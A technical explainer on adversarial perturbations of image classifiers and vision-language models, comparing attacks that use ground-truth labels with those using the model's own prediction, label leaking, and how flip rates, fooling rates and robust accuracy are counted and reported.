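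Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. In *Revisiting DeepFool*, Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested this by shrinking DeepFool's perturbations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If a perturbation is the smallest that works, any shrinking should restore the original prediction, but the share of images on which the prediction still changed fell sharply only when the perturbations were shrunk to about 90% of their length. In another CIFAR-10 test, adding a step that turns the perturbation to meet the boundary at a right angle cut its average L2 size from 0.17 to 0.11 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. The distance DeepFool reports is thus an upper limit on the smallest change that would flip the prediction.

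### Moving the whole output distribution

The methods so far store one class from the clean run. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced virtual adversarial training, which stores all the probabilities. At each training step, the method finds the small change to an input that most disturbs the model's output, then trains the model to be less sensitive to that change. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) explains that "virtual" refers to the labels, which the network itself assigns, so the method can use unlabelled data.

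The disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the clean probabilities and q for the altered ones, the search is for the r that maximises

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over j of p_j · log( p_j / q_j )

subject to an L2 budget. In the altered logits, the gradient of this objective is q − p. It has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient, with the clean distribution in place of the one-hot vector.

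On the clean input, q equals p, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0) and an attack that starts there never moves. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) reaches the same result by noting that the divergence is never negative and equals zero when r is zero. The clean input is therefore a minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient.

The attacker therefore has to use curvature. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) approximates the divergence near the clean input as ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The divergence grows fastest along the dominant eigenvector of H, which the method finds by power iteration. It picks a random direction, takes a tiny step that way, computes the gradient there, and rescales the gradient to get the new direction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* found that a single round was enough for good performance on its benchmarks,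 but that result is about training and doesn't show how often one round finds a perturbation that flips the prediction.

PGD with cross-entropy also usually starts at a random point, but it can start at the clean image because the gradient there, (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078), is nonzero.

A large divergence also doesn't reliably show that the prediction has changed. The flip in the running example has a KL divergence of about 0.076. Swapping the logits of fox and dog, which gives dog 0.348 and fox 0.078, produces a divergence of about 0.406, but the model still predicts cat with the same confidence.

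The curvature approximation gives the same value for a perturbation r and its opposite, −r, so the direction it finds could make the model more confident in the clean class. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that in the linear two-class case, with a small enough budget, the exact divergence is larger towards the decision boundary than away from it. But the difference is slight. If the model gives its top class a probability of 0.8 and the budget allows a logit shift of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.022 towards the boundary and 0.018 away from it. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library that includes the method as an attack, warns that the method is not intended to cause misclassification.

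### Lower confidence without a flip

Confidence settles whether the prediction has flipped only at the extremes. With K classes:

- If confidence in the clean class is below 1/K, the prediction has flipped. The other K − 1 classes share more than (K − 1)/K between them, so at least one of them must have more than 1/K.
- If it is above 1/2, the prediction has not flipped, because the other classes together have less than 1/2.
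- Between the two, either can happen.

With two classes, the thresholds coincide, and the attacker can tell from confidence alone whether the prediction has flipped. With three, the uncertain range runs from one third to one half. Logits of (1.7, 1.6, 0.6) and (1.7, 1.8, −0.3) give almost the same confidence in cat, about 0.447 and 0.446, but only the second is a flip. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. Confidence in the clean class could fall to 0.1 with the other 999 classes at about 0.0009 each, and the prediction would still be far from flipping.

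Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study attacks that deliberately distort a model's confidence without changing its predictions. Their underconfidence attack stores the predicted class and tries to shrink the gap between its probability and that of the next most likely class. It accepts a change only if the gap shrinks and the predicted class stays the same. Against a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the attack cut average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465, using an average of 74 queries per image. No predictions changed, so accuracy stayed the same and a count of flipped predictions would have been zero.

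Raising confidence was harder in their tests. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, the same network needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount.

The underconfidence attack needs no ground-truth label, but another attack by the same researchers does, because it lowers confidence where the model is right and raises it where the model is wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) had already used that strategy in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack changes the confidence in the predicted class and halves the step whenever the prediction would flip.

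The attack harms people who rely on confidence to decide which predictions to accept. Galil and El-Yaniv measure this harm by ranking a model's predictions by confidence, computing the error rate among the most confident share, and averaging that rate over every possible share. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an attack with a budget of 0.005 and no access to the model's parameters raised this average from about 7% to 44%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%.

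### Searching by queries

An attacker without gradients has to try changes to the image and check how they affect the scores. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) does this by painting thin rectangles on the image. The rectangles can cover up to a nominal 1% or 2% of the image's area, and their pixels can take any colour. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 2% is about 21 rectangles of 24 by 2 pixels if none overlap.

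The attack runs the model once on the clean image, stores the top-1 class, and tries to minimise the softmax probability of that class. In the first phase, it tries 25 random rectangles at a time and keeps the one that gives the lowest confidence, even if all 25 raise it. It stops adding rectangles once the average coverage across the batch of images reaches the threshold or the attack reaches its limit on rectangles. It then removes one rectangle at a time, tries 25 replacements, and accepts a replacement only if it lowers the confidence further. The search on an image ends when its top-1 class changes.

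The second phase matters most when coverage is low. With slightly shorter rectangles on a ResNet-50, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. Part of the gain may come from the extra queries, since the version without replacements stopped when the first phase ended.

Gupta and colleagues use "clean class" to mean the model's prediction. In their ImageNet tests, this prediction always matches the ground-truth label because they keep only images that the model classifies correctly. They describe their CIFAR images as randomly sampled, so the prediction and the label may not always match there.

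When an attack only minimises the probability of cat, the probability that cat loses can go to any other class. As the search proceeds, different rivals may take turns in second place without any of them gaining enough to overtake cat. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this "class drift". To counter it, they run the untargeted attack for a few steps, see which rival is leading, and then switch to a targeted attack that raises that rival's probability.

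They tested it on Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that improve its objective. These are the success rates against a ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 steps:

| Objective | Untargeted | With the switch to a target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Margin | 98.7% | 98.7% |

The switch does not help the margin objective, which already tracks the strongest competing class. Square Attack uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients cannot explain the gap between the two objectives here. The margin therefore helps in a second way, separate from its well-behaved gradient, by directing the search towards a class that could become the top prediction.

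Success depends on which rival class the attack targets. With SimBA, which lowers the class probability directly, the switch raised success on the ResNet-50 from 43% to 70% with up to 10,000 steps, while targeting a random class cut it to 14%. In a separate comparison, targeting the clean image's runner-up from the start did almost as well as exploring first (79% against 80%). STROKE's objective is also a single probability, so it may be open to the same drift, but Tariolle and Yger did not test it.

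They found no benefit on two adversarially trained networks. On the one they examined in detail, the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 steps or failed to succeed within the budget, so there were few images on which a better direction could help. They tested only ImageNet, and expect less drift with fewer classes because fewer classes can receive the probability that the clean class loses.

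Tariolle and Yger lower the probability of the ground-truth label. They assume that the model classifies the clean image correctly, but they describe their 100 test images as a random sample and don't mention filtering out misclassified ones. Their algorithm would stop before its first step on an image that the model already misclassifies, whereas an algorithm that stored the model's own prediction would still have a class to attack.

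## What changes when the attack is given the ground-truth label instead?

Nothing changes if the model classifies the clean input correctly, because its top-1 prediction is then the ground-truth label and both attacks use the same loss and gradient. With the same budget, step size and random start, they produce identical altered images. Any difference must come from misclassified inputs, such as the roughly 10,800 ImageNet validation images for which the prediction of Kurakin and colleagues' network differs from the recorded label.

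### When the model is wrong about the clean input

Suppose the dataset labels the animal in the running example as a fox. The gradient of the loss in the logits is still the list of probabilities for cat, fox and dog, (0.574, 0.348, 0.078), with 1 subtracted from the class under attack:

- prediction-stability attack, with cat in the loss: (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078)
- label-based attack, with fox in the loss: (0.574, −0.652, 0.078)

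Both attackers want to raise their loss. The first therefore lowers cat and raises fox, and the second does the opposite. An attacker can only change the logits through the pixels, but adding each gradient to the logits once gives an idea of the effect:

| | Cat | Fox | Dog | Top-1 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | cat |
| After the prediction-stability step | 0.394 | 0.518 | 0.088 | fox |
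| After the label-based step | 0.793 | 0.141 | 0.065 | cat |

The label-based attack has made the model more confident in a prediction that was already wrong. It succeeds when the model predicts anything other than fox, so it had succeeded before changing any pixels. The prediction-stability attack had not, because it succeeds only when the prediction differs from the one on the clean image.

The two attacks also conflict if the label is not the runner-up. If the dataset labels the animal as a dog, the label-based gradient is (0.574, 0.348, −0.922), which still raises cat's logit the most. This happens on every misclassified input, because each class other than the label has a gradient equal to its own probability, and the clean class has the highest probability. A small step along this gradient in the logits therefore always widens the clean class's margin.

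When the model already misclassifies a photograph, the result of a label-based attack depends on when the attack stops. An attack that checks for success before its first step returns the photograph unchanged, while one that always runs for ten steps pushes it further from the labelled class. The model is usually wrong in both cases, so an error count doesn't show the difference, but the photograph altered by the ten-step attack now carries information about its label.

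### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that a model can exploit the information an attack carries about the true label. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, replacing half the images in each batch of 32 with attacked versions. They made these with the one-step fast gradient sign method, using the true label in the loss and choosing ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. They then attacked the validation images with the same method.

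For comparison, they trained and tested another network using a single step towards the class that the model rated least likely, which does not require the true label. These are the top-1 accuracies:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

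The network in the first row was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at every budget. At ε = 8, it must have correctly classified at least 6,050 attacked images whose clean versions it misclassified.

Kurakin and colleagues call this "label leaking". The pattern of pixel changes depends on which class the attacker puts in the loss, so fox gives one pattern and cat gives another. During training, the fox pattern appears only on photographs labelled fox, so the network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the animal. Kurakin and colleagues believe this is possible because a single step is a simple and predictable transformation.

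A prediction-stability attack cannot leak the label in this way. Its pattern depends only on the photograph, the model and perhaps some random noise, so it adds no information about the label to the photograph.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an altered image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. Comparing clean and attacked accuracy can miss this. They re-examined an older adversarially trained classifier for MNIST and found that it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, so the error rate was higher on attacked images than on clean ones at all seven budgets they list.

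Because of leaking, they advise replacing the true label with the predicted one when evaluating robustness. They suggest the virtual adversarial training objective as an alternative.

This advice is for testing, and using the predicted label in training worked badly. A network trained on one-step attacks against its own predictions had 40.0% accuracy on true-label attacks at ε = 16, barely above the 36.7% of a network without adversarial training. Training on attacks that targeted the least likely class gave 72.2%.

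### Leaking without true labels in training

A model can score higher on true-label attacks than on clean images even when its training attacks did not use true labels. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using one-step attacks towards the least likely class. The network scored 92.3% on clean images, 90.7% on attacks of the same kind at ε = 16, and 95.2% on one-step attacks that used the true label.

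The ImageNet results also contain a hint of this. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on adversarial images made by stepping towards random classes scored 76.5% on true-label attacks at ε = 8 and 76.4% on clean images, so the attack did not lower its accuracy.

These networks never trained on the patterns that true-label attacks produce, so the original explanation cannot be complete. Na and colleagues argue that leaking is a natural result of adversarial training. They measured how the gradient changes as an image moves away from its clean version, averaging over 128 test images. For their adversarially trained 20-layer networks, the gradient soon became slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at the clean image. Continuing in the original direction would then lower the loss, so an attacker who takes one long step can end up helping the model.

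That could explain why a larger step sometimes does less damage than a smaller one. In the 110-layer network, accuracy under true-label attacks was 86.0% at ε = 2 and rose to 95.2% at ε = 16. It is less clear whether this also explains accuracy above the clean level, which requires the loss on some misclassified images to fall below its starting value. A slightly negative average correlation does not establish that this happens.

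The advice on testing holds despite this finding. The test images that produced 95.2% accuracy were still made using the true label, and accuracy on the least-likely-class images stayed below accuracy on clean images.

### The number of steps matters more

Using the predicted label fixes only part of the problem. When the model classifies the clean input correctly, one-step attacks with the predicted and true labels produce the same image, so a network that has learned to recognise the attack's pattern can still do so. The change removes the help the network gets on inputs it would otherwise misclassify, but it does not make the attack stronger.

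Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, and its accuracy against that attack was 73.9% at ε = 16. A network trained the same way had 1.5% accuracy against a multi-step version. Neither attack uses the true label, so label leaking can't explain the difference.

Kurakin and colleagues also report that leaking disappears with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied and harder to predict. The disappearance is also consistent with Na and colleagues' explanation, since an attacker who recomputes the gradient after every short step is less likely to overshoot. Na and colleagues' network was 95.2% accurate on one-step attacks at ε = 16, but only 9.2% accurate on a multi-step true-label attack with a quarter of that budget.

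Label leaking in its original form is therefore mostly of historical interest. Evaluators now generally use multi-step attacks such as PGD, or collections of attacks, and often give them the ground-truth label. But using more steps doesn't rule out every way a model could exploit that label.

### A recent case: ATAC

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and does the same for a sentence such as "a photo of a fox" for each class. Its top-1 class is the one whose sentence has the embedding closest in direction to the image's. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, propose a defence that corrects the image's embedding at test time, without retraining CLIP:

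1. Make five copies of the image, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction.
2. Compute the difference between the embedding of the original image and that of each copy.
3. Average the five differences, and measure how closely they agree in direction with the average. A value of 1 means that they all point the same way.
4. If the agreement is above 0.85, use the average as an estimate of the direction that will undo the attack, and move the embedding accordingly. Otherwise, leave it alone.

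The method relies on flips and rotations to disrupt adversarial perturbations. Su and Balogh expect the differences to line up for an attacked image and scatter for a clean one.

ATAC was tested on 13 datasets against a ten-step PGD attack that used the ground-truth label and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Without a defence, CLIP's average accuracy was 62.57% on clean images and 0.11% on attacked ones. With ATAC, it was 60.20% on clean images and 80.94% on attacked ones. On Country211, accuracy with ATAC rose from 16.45% on clean images to 65.55% on attacked ones, so at least 49% of the images must have been misclassified when clean and classified correctly after the attack.

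Su and Balogh suspect that the attack relies too heavily on the true label. Raising the loss on that label pushes the embedding away from the correct class, and the direction of the push shows where the embedding should go. This resembles label leaking, except that the attack takes ten steps and the defence isn't trained on attacked images.

To test the idea, they varied how much the attack depended on the label, using up to 4,000 test images from each of six datasets. These are the average accuracies on attacked images:

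| Attack | Use of the label | CLIP alone | CLIP with ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, 4/255 | raises the label's loss for ten steps | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | the same, with a far larger budget | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD with early stopping | stops once the prediction is wrong | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| Unsupervised PGD | none: moves the embedding away from its clean position | 10.04% | 37.51% |
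| Targeted PGD | only to rule it out as the target | 0.21% | 35.44% |

ATAC's accuracy on clean images from these datasets averages about 58.1%, so the last three attacks bring it below the clean level. Su and Balogh conclude that the excess over clean accuracy disappears completely when the label has less influence. This is true of the averages, but on DTD, a texture dataset, ATAC still scored 49.73% with early stopping, compared with 38.46% on clean images.

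The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because early stopping also makes the perturbation smaller and the unsupervised attack is weaker even against CLIP alone. A cleaner test would run the same ten-step attack with CLIP's own clean prediction in place of the label, which none of these variants does. This would change the attack only on images that CLIP misclassifies. Those are also the images on which accuracy could rise above the clean level, apart from the few clean images where ATAC turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

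ATAC's 81.36% is not a worst-case figure, because an attacker who knows the true label does much better by aiming for some other class than by pushing directly away from the label. R-TPT, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison, averages about 32.6% on the same six datasets under standard, untargeted PGD. ATAC leads it by about 49 points under that attack, but by only about 3 if ATAC's score under the targeted attack is used instead. The 3-point gap compares scores from different attacks, since R-TPT's score still comes from the untargeted one.

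Su and Balogh also designed two attacks with full knowledge of the defence. They tested them on a partly different set of six datasets, where ATAC's accuracy under standard PGD was 76.67%. One attack tries to avoid triggering the correction, and reduced accuracy to 24.25%. The other deliberately triggers it while maximising the loss of the whole system, including the correction, and reduced accuracy to 7.21%. Attacking the defence directly therefore exposes much more of ATAC's weakness than removing label information does.

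The scoring rule also matters. Su and Balogh give credit for a correctly classified attacked image even if the model misclassified the clean version. If a model had to classify both versions correctly to get credit, ATAC would gain nothing from labels leaked on images it misclassifies when clean, and its average across the 13 datasets could not exceed its clean accuracy of 60.20%.

### What software libraries do when no label is supplied

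Some widely used software still follows the advice to use the predicted label by default. The documentation for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module says that users of several untargeted attacks should supply labels only if they want to use the true ones. Otherwise, the library uses the model's predictions to avoid label leaking. These attacks include the fast gradient method as well as Auto-PGD and AutoAttack, which take many steps. The original finding gives less reason for the default in multi-step attacks, but the default still turns them into prediction-stability attacks.

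CleverHans 2.1.0, released in 2018, follows the same rule. The attack moves the prediction away from a label the user supplies, or towards a target the user supplies. If the user supplies neither, the library runs an untargeted attack on the model's own prediction. Its basic iterative method, a multi-step version of the fast gradient method, computes this prediction on the clean input and stores it before the first step.

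In Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, the user must supply labels for the fast gradient sign method. Labels are optional for FAB, another attack in the library, which uses the model's predicted labels if none are given. Two researchers can therefore run the same attack with the same budget but attack different classes, because one supplied the dataset's labels and the other didn't.

### Working without labels and comparing results

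An attacker who only wants errors may not lose much by lacking labels. Suppose a model has 78.4% accuracy and the attacker can change every prediction. Changing them all makes the model wrong on at least 78.4% of inputs, because every correct prediction becomes an error. Of the 21.6% it originally misclassified, some will move to another wrong class and others may move to the right one. An attacker with labels would leave those inputs alone and reach 100% error, so having the labels adds at most 21.6 percentage points.

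The guarantee gets weaker as the model gets less accurate. Below 50% accuracy, changing every prediction could in principle reduce the model's errors. An attacker with only a few photographs can avoid the problem by labeling them by hand.

Researchers with unlabelled data, such as photographs collected after a model goes into use, can run only the prediction-stability attack. It measures how easily the model's predictions change, but not how often they are wrong.

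The choice of label also complicates comparisons between papers. Suppose two evaluations report accuracy on attacked images, including images that the model misclassified before the attack. If one uses ground-truth labels and the other uses the model's predictions, their results can differ by as much as the model's clean error rate, even with the same model, budget and random starts. The difference disappears if both evaluations test only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

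A paper's description of its software may not show which class its attack moved away from. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues ask researchers to report the library version, the attack and its parameter values, and to compare results only within one major version. Their sample report gives the version, the fast gradient sign method, a budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 97.9%. It omits whether the user supplied labels, although in that version this determines which class the attack moves away from.

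## How are flips counted, and how does the flip rate relate to accuracy?

To count flips, an evaluator runs one model on the clean and altered versions of each input and checks whether the two top-1 classes differ. A pair scores 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and the flip rate is the average score:

flip rate = (1/N) · sum over i of 1[ h(x'_i) ≠ h(x_i) ]

N is the number of pairs, h is the model, as before, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

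The evaluator has to compare each input's predictions before and after the attack, because the class totals can stay the same even when predictions flip. Suppose a model labels each of 1,000 photographs "cat" or "fox", and predicts "cat" for 500 of them before an attack and for 500 after it. It may have changed none of its predictions or all 1,000.

### Flips per trial and images that flip at least once

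Evaluators often make several altered versions of each image, so they can count flips per version or per image. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its "instance flip rate" is the share of clean-and-altered pairs in which the answer changes. Its "image vulnerability" is the share of images with at least one altered version that changes the answer. If one of an image's ten altered versions changes the answer, the image adds one flip in ten pairs to the instance flip rate but counts fully towards image vulnerability.

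Wani and colleagues applied natural alterations to the images. They shifted, cropped, padded, rescaled and rotated them by preset amounts and wrote text on them, without searching for a change that would alter the answer. The resulting rates are therefore little evidence of resistance to an attacker. When they separately ran PGD, an optimised attack, with a budget of 8/255, it succeeded more than 79% of the time.

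These are some of their results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on multiple-choice questions:

| Alteration | Versions per image | Flip rate per trial | Images that flip at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Text such as "Answer is B" | up to 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% |
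| All alterations together | at least 24 | 7.9% | 37.6% |

The two rates are equal for rescaling because each image has only one rescaled version. A single rotation is about twice as likely as a single shift to flip the answer, but rotations and shifts flip almost the same share of images at least once, because each image gets eight shifts and only two rotations. Adding more versions can raise this share but cannot lower it, so the share means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of versions.

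Flips are concentrated in a minority of images. Only 37.6% of images flip at least once in 24 trials, whereas about 86% would if every trial had an independent 7.9% chance of a flip. Images that flip at least once do so on five or more of their versions on average.

For an optimised attack with random restarts, the share of inputs that flip at least once is usually the more relevant measure, because an attacker needs only one restart to succeed.

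### A test on 1,000 images

Suppose an evaluator runs a prediction-stability attack on 1,000 labelled photographs, of which the model classifies 800 correctly before the attack. The attack checks each alteration it tries and stops at the first flip. These invented results cover every possible outcome:

| Clean prediction | Prediction after the attack | Images | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 480 | yes |
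| Correct | Unchanged | 320 | no |
| Wrong | Correct | 60 | yes |
| Wrong | A different wrong class | 90 | yes |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 50 | no |

The same five counts give five different summary figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (480 + 60 + 90) / 1,000 | 63% | no |
| Success rate on correct inputs | 480 / 800 | 60% | yes |
| Accuracy on the altered images | (320 + 60) / 1,000 | 38% | yes |
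| Fall in accuracy | 80% − 38% | 42 points | yes |
| Robust accuracy | 320 / 1,000 | 32% | yes |

The flip rate covers all 1,000 images, while the success rate covers only the 800 that the model classified correctly before the attack. The attack flipped 60% of those 800 and 75% of the other 200, so the success rate is 60% and the flip rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 63%. If only 20 of the 200 misclassified images had flipped, the flip rate would have been 50%, which is lower than the success rate.

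Accuracy fell by only 42 points because some flips do not reduce it. The 90 moves between wrong classes leave accuracy unchanged, and the 60 corrections each cancel one of the 480 new errors. In percentage points, with corrections at 6 and moves between wrong classes at 9:

fall in accuracy = flip rate − 2 × corrections − moves between wrong classes = 63 − 12 − 9 = 42

Corrections count twice because each one adds to the flip rate and also offsets a loss.

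Accuracy on the altered images is 6 points higher than robust accuracy because it counts the 60 corrections. Robust accuracy excludes them because the model misclassified the clean versions. A label-based attack that left already misclassified images unchanged would make no corrections, so accuracy on its altered images would be 32%.

Only the flip rate can be computed without labels, but it limits the other figures. A prediction that is right both before and after the attack has not flipped, so robust accuracy is at most 100% − 63% = 37%. Actual robust accuracy is 5 points lower because the model gave the same wrong answer both times for 50 images.

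An evaluator who also knows that clean accuracy is 80% can bound the success rate. If all 200 misclassified images flipped, 430 of the 630 flips hit correct predictions, and the success rate is 53.75%. If none of them flipped, all 630 flips hit correct predictions, and the success rate is 78.75%. The bounds move closer together as clean accuracy rises and meet at 100%.

### Many flips with little change in accuracy

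The flip rate and the fall in accuracy can differ by much more than in the invented test, especially when the alterations are not optimised. Across 83,783 trials, Wani and colleagues counted 2,821 changes from a right answer to a wrong one and 2,690 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.16 percentage points.

Part of this balance comes from the design. The text overlays always named an option the model had not chosen, so they could point to the correct answer only when the model was wrong. Without the overlays, the counts are 2,136 and 1,809, and accuracy still fell by only about 0.45 points.

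These counts also leave out flips from one wrong answer to another. The sideways shifts flipped the answer in 6.2% of 27,944 trials, or about 1,730 times. Only 1,312 of those flips changed whether the answer was right, so roughly 400 must have replaced one wrong answer with another.

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*. They asked four models multiple-choice questions about breast X-rays, then reordered the options and added filler ones without changing the images. The models changed between 40% and 99% of their answers, mostly from one wrong answer to another. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest rate, on a standard scale for grading findings, where only 2.9% of its original answers were right. A success rate computed only on questions the model first answered correctly would exclude the other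 97.1%.

When Nam and colleagues reworded the questions instead, InternVL3-8B changed 37.6% of its answers about breast density, but its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that rewording had almost no effect.

Nor does a low flip rate identify the more accurate of two models. Wani and colleagues compared several on the same benchmark:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Images that flip at least once |
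|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |

The least accurate model changes its answer on the fewest images. In each of the three families, the larger model listed is more accurate than the smaller one but changes its answer on more images.

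### One name for different quantities

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) made "fooling rate" a common term. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image to change the model's prediction. The paper's algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't yet flip an image's prediction, DeepFool finds a small extra change that does. The algorithm adds this change to the pattern and brings the result back within the size limit. It repeats the whole pass until the fooling rate, the share of images whose predictions flip, is high enough.

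The algorithm and the fooling rate both compare each prediction with the model's own clean prediction. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, which is the same as the flip rate. With an L-infinity budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, patterns computed from 10,000 training images flipped between 77.8% and 93.7% of predictions on the ImageNet validation set, depending on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe these results as misclassification, but their formula also counts changes from a wrong class to the right one.

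Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, cite that work for the term "fooling rate" but define it differently. They simulate an attack on a system that identifies military vehicles in radar images, in which the attacker places metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. They divide the number of images whose predictions go from right to wrong by the number the model first got right. In the invented test, the fooling rate would be 63% by the 2016 definition and 60% by theirs.

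The choice hardly affects their own result. The main network they attack has a test accuracy of 99.6%, so their fooling rate of 69.1% corresponds to a flip rate between 68.8% and 69.2%. The choice would matter much more when comparing this figure with one for a less accurate network.

"Attack success rate" is just as ambiguous. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. Its attacks change only the sound given to models that process sound, video and text together. One of them pushes the model's internal representation of the sound away from its clean position and reaches a success rate of 89.12% on a multiple-choice benchmark. An attacker could run this attack without labels, but would need them to calculate that success rate.

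Another of their benchmarks has free-text answers rather than a fixed list of classes. Two differently worded sentences may give the same answer, so counting every change of wording as a flip would make the measure useless. Hussain and colleagues have a language model judge each answer, and they count an attack as successful when the verdict changes from correct to incorrect. Their figure for this benchmark therefore also depends on how reliably the judge applies its standard.

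Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*, describe their winning attack on a classifier of simulated particle collisions. Their stated goal is to change the model's prediction, while the competition's "fooling ratio" counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. The two definitions give the same count here because the model classified all 5,000 clean examples correctly.

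Authors can avoid the ambiguity by publishing the five counts from the invented test. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### Do all flips matter equally?

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, object that the fooling rate counts all flips equally, so a change from one dog breed to another counts as much as a change from a dog to a vehicle. This matters on ImageNet, where dogs make up 12% of the categories. In one of their examples, DeepFool changes a network's prediction for a picture of a mixing bowl to "eggnog", a drink usually photographed in a bowl-like container. Another attack changes the prediction for the same picture to "viaduct", which also counts as one flip.

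One of several proposed measures of severity, FR@K, counts an attack as successful only if the clean class falls out of the model's top K classes. With K = 1, this is the ordinary flip rate. In the running example, cat falls from first place to second, so the attack succeeds at K = 1 but fails at K = 2.

Two other measures count a flip only if the old and new classes are sufficiently different. One measures similarity in meaning using WordNet, a database of relationships between words. The other estimates visual similarity by comparing the directions of the network's last-layer weights for each class. All these measures compare the model's predictions before and after the attack, so they need no ground-truth labels.

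Mopuri and colleagues tested seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 images that the networks classified correctly. DeepFool nearly always only swapped the top two classes, and it never pushed the clean class below third place. PGD pushed it much further down. To summarise the results for different values of K, the researchers computed the area under the FR@K curve. It was between 0.68 and 0.83 for PGD, depending on the network, and 0.02 for DeepFool on all four.

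This gap arises largely because DeepFool stops at the first flip, while PGD can keep going. A low FR@K score for DeepFool is therefore not evidence that the network is robust to attacks that push the clean class further down the ranking.

The objection is a good reason to report severity alongside the flip rate, but a weak reason to replace the flip rate. Mopuri and colleagues themselves accept that, for robustness, a model should avoid every kind of flip. Which flips are most harmful also depends on how the model is used. Confusing two dog breeds does little harm in a system that only has to detect animals on a road, but it is the main failure to worry about in an app that identifies breeds.

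### How to run a fair count

The clean and altered inputs should go through identical processing, and the evaluator should take the clean class from the processed clean image. If only the altered image is saved as a compressed JPEG, some flips may come from the compression. In a small supplementary test by Wani and colleagues, JPEG compression alone flipped 7.4% of predictions. In their main experiment, shrinking images to 90% and restoring their original size flipped 7.9%.

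Rounding can also remove flips. Attacks usually compute with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. If an attack changes a whole-number pixel value by less than 0.5, saving the image restores the original value. A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary may therefore stop working once the image is saved. The evaluator should round the clean and perturbed images in the same way, then count flips.

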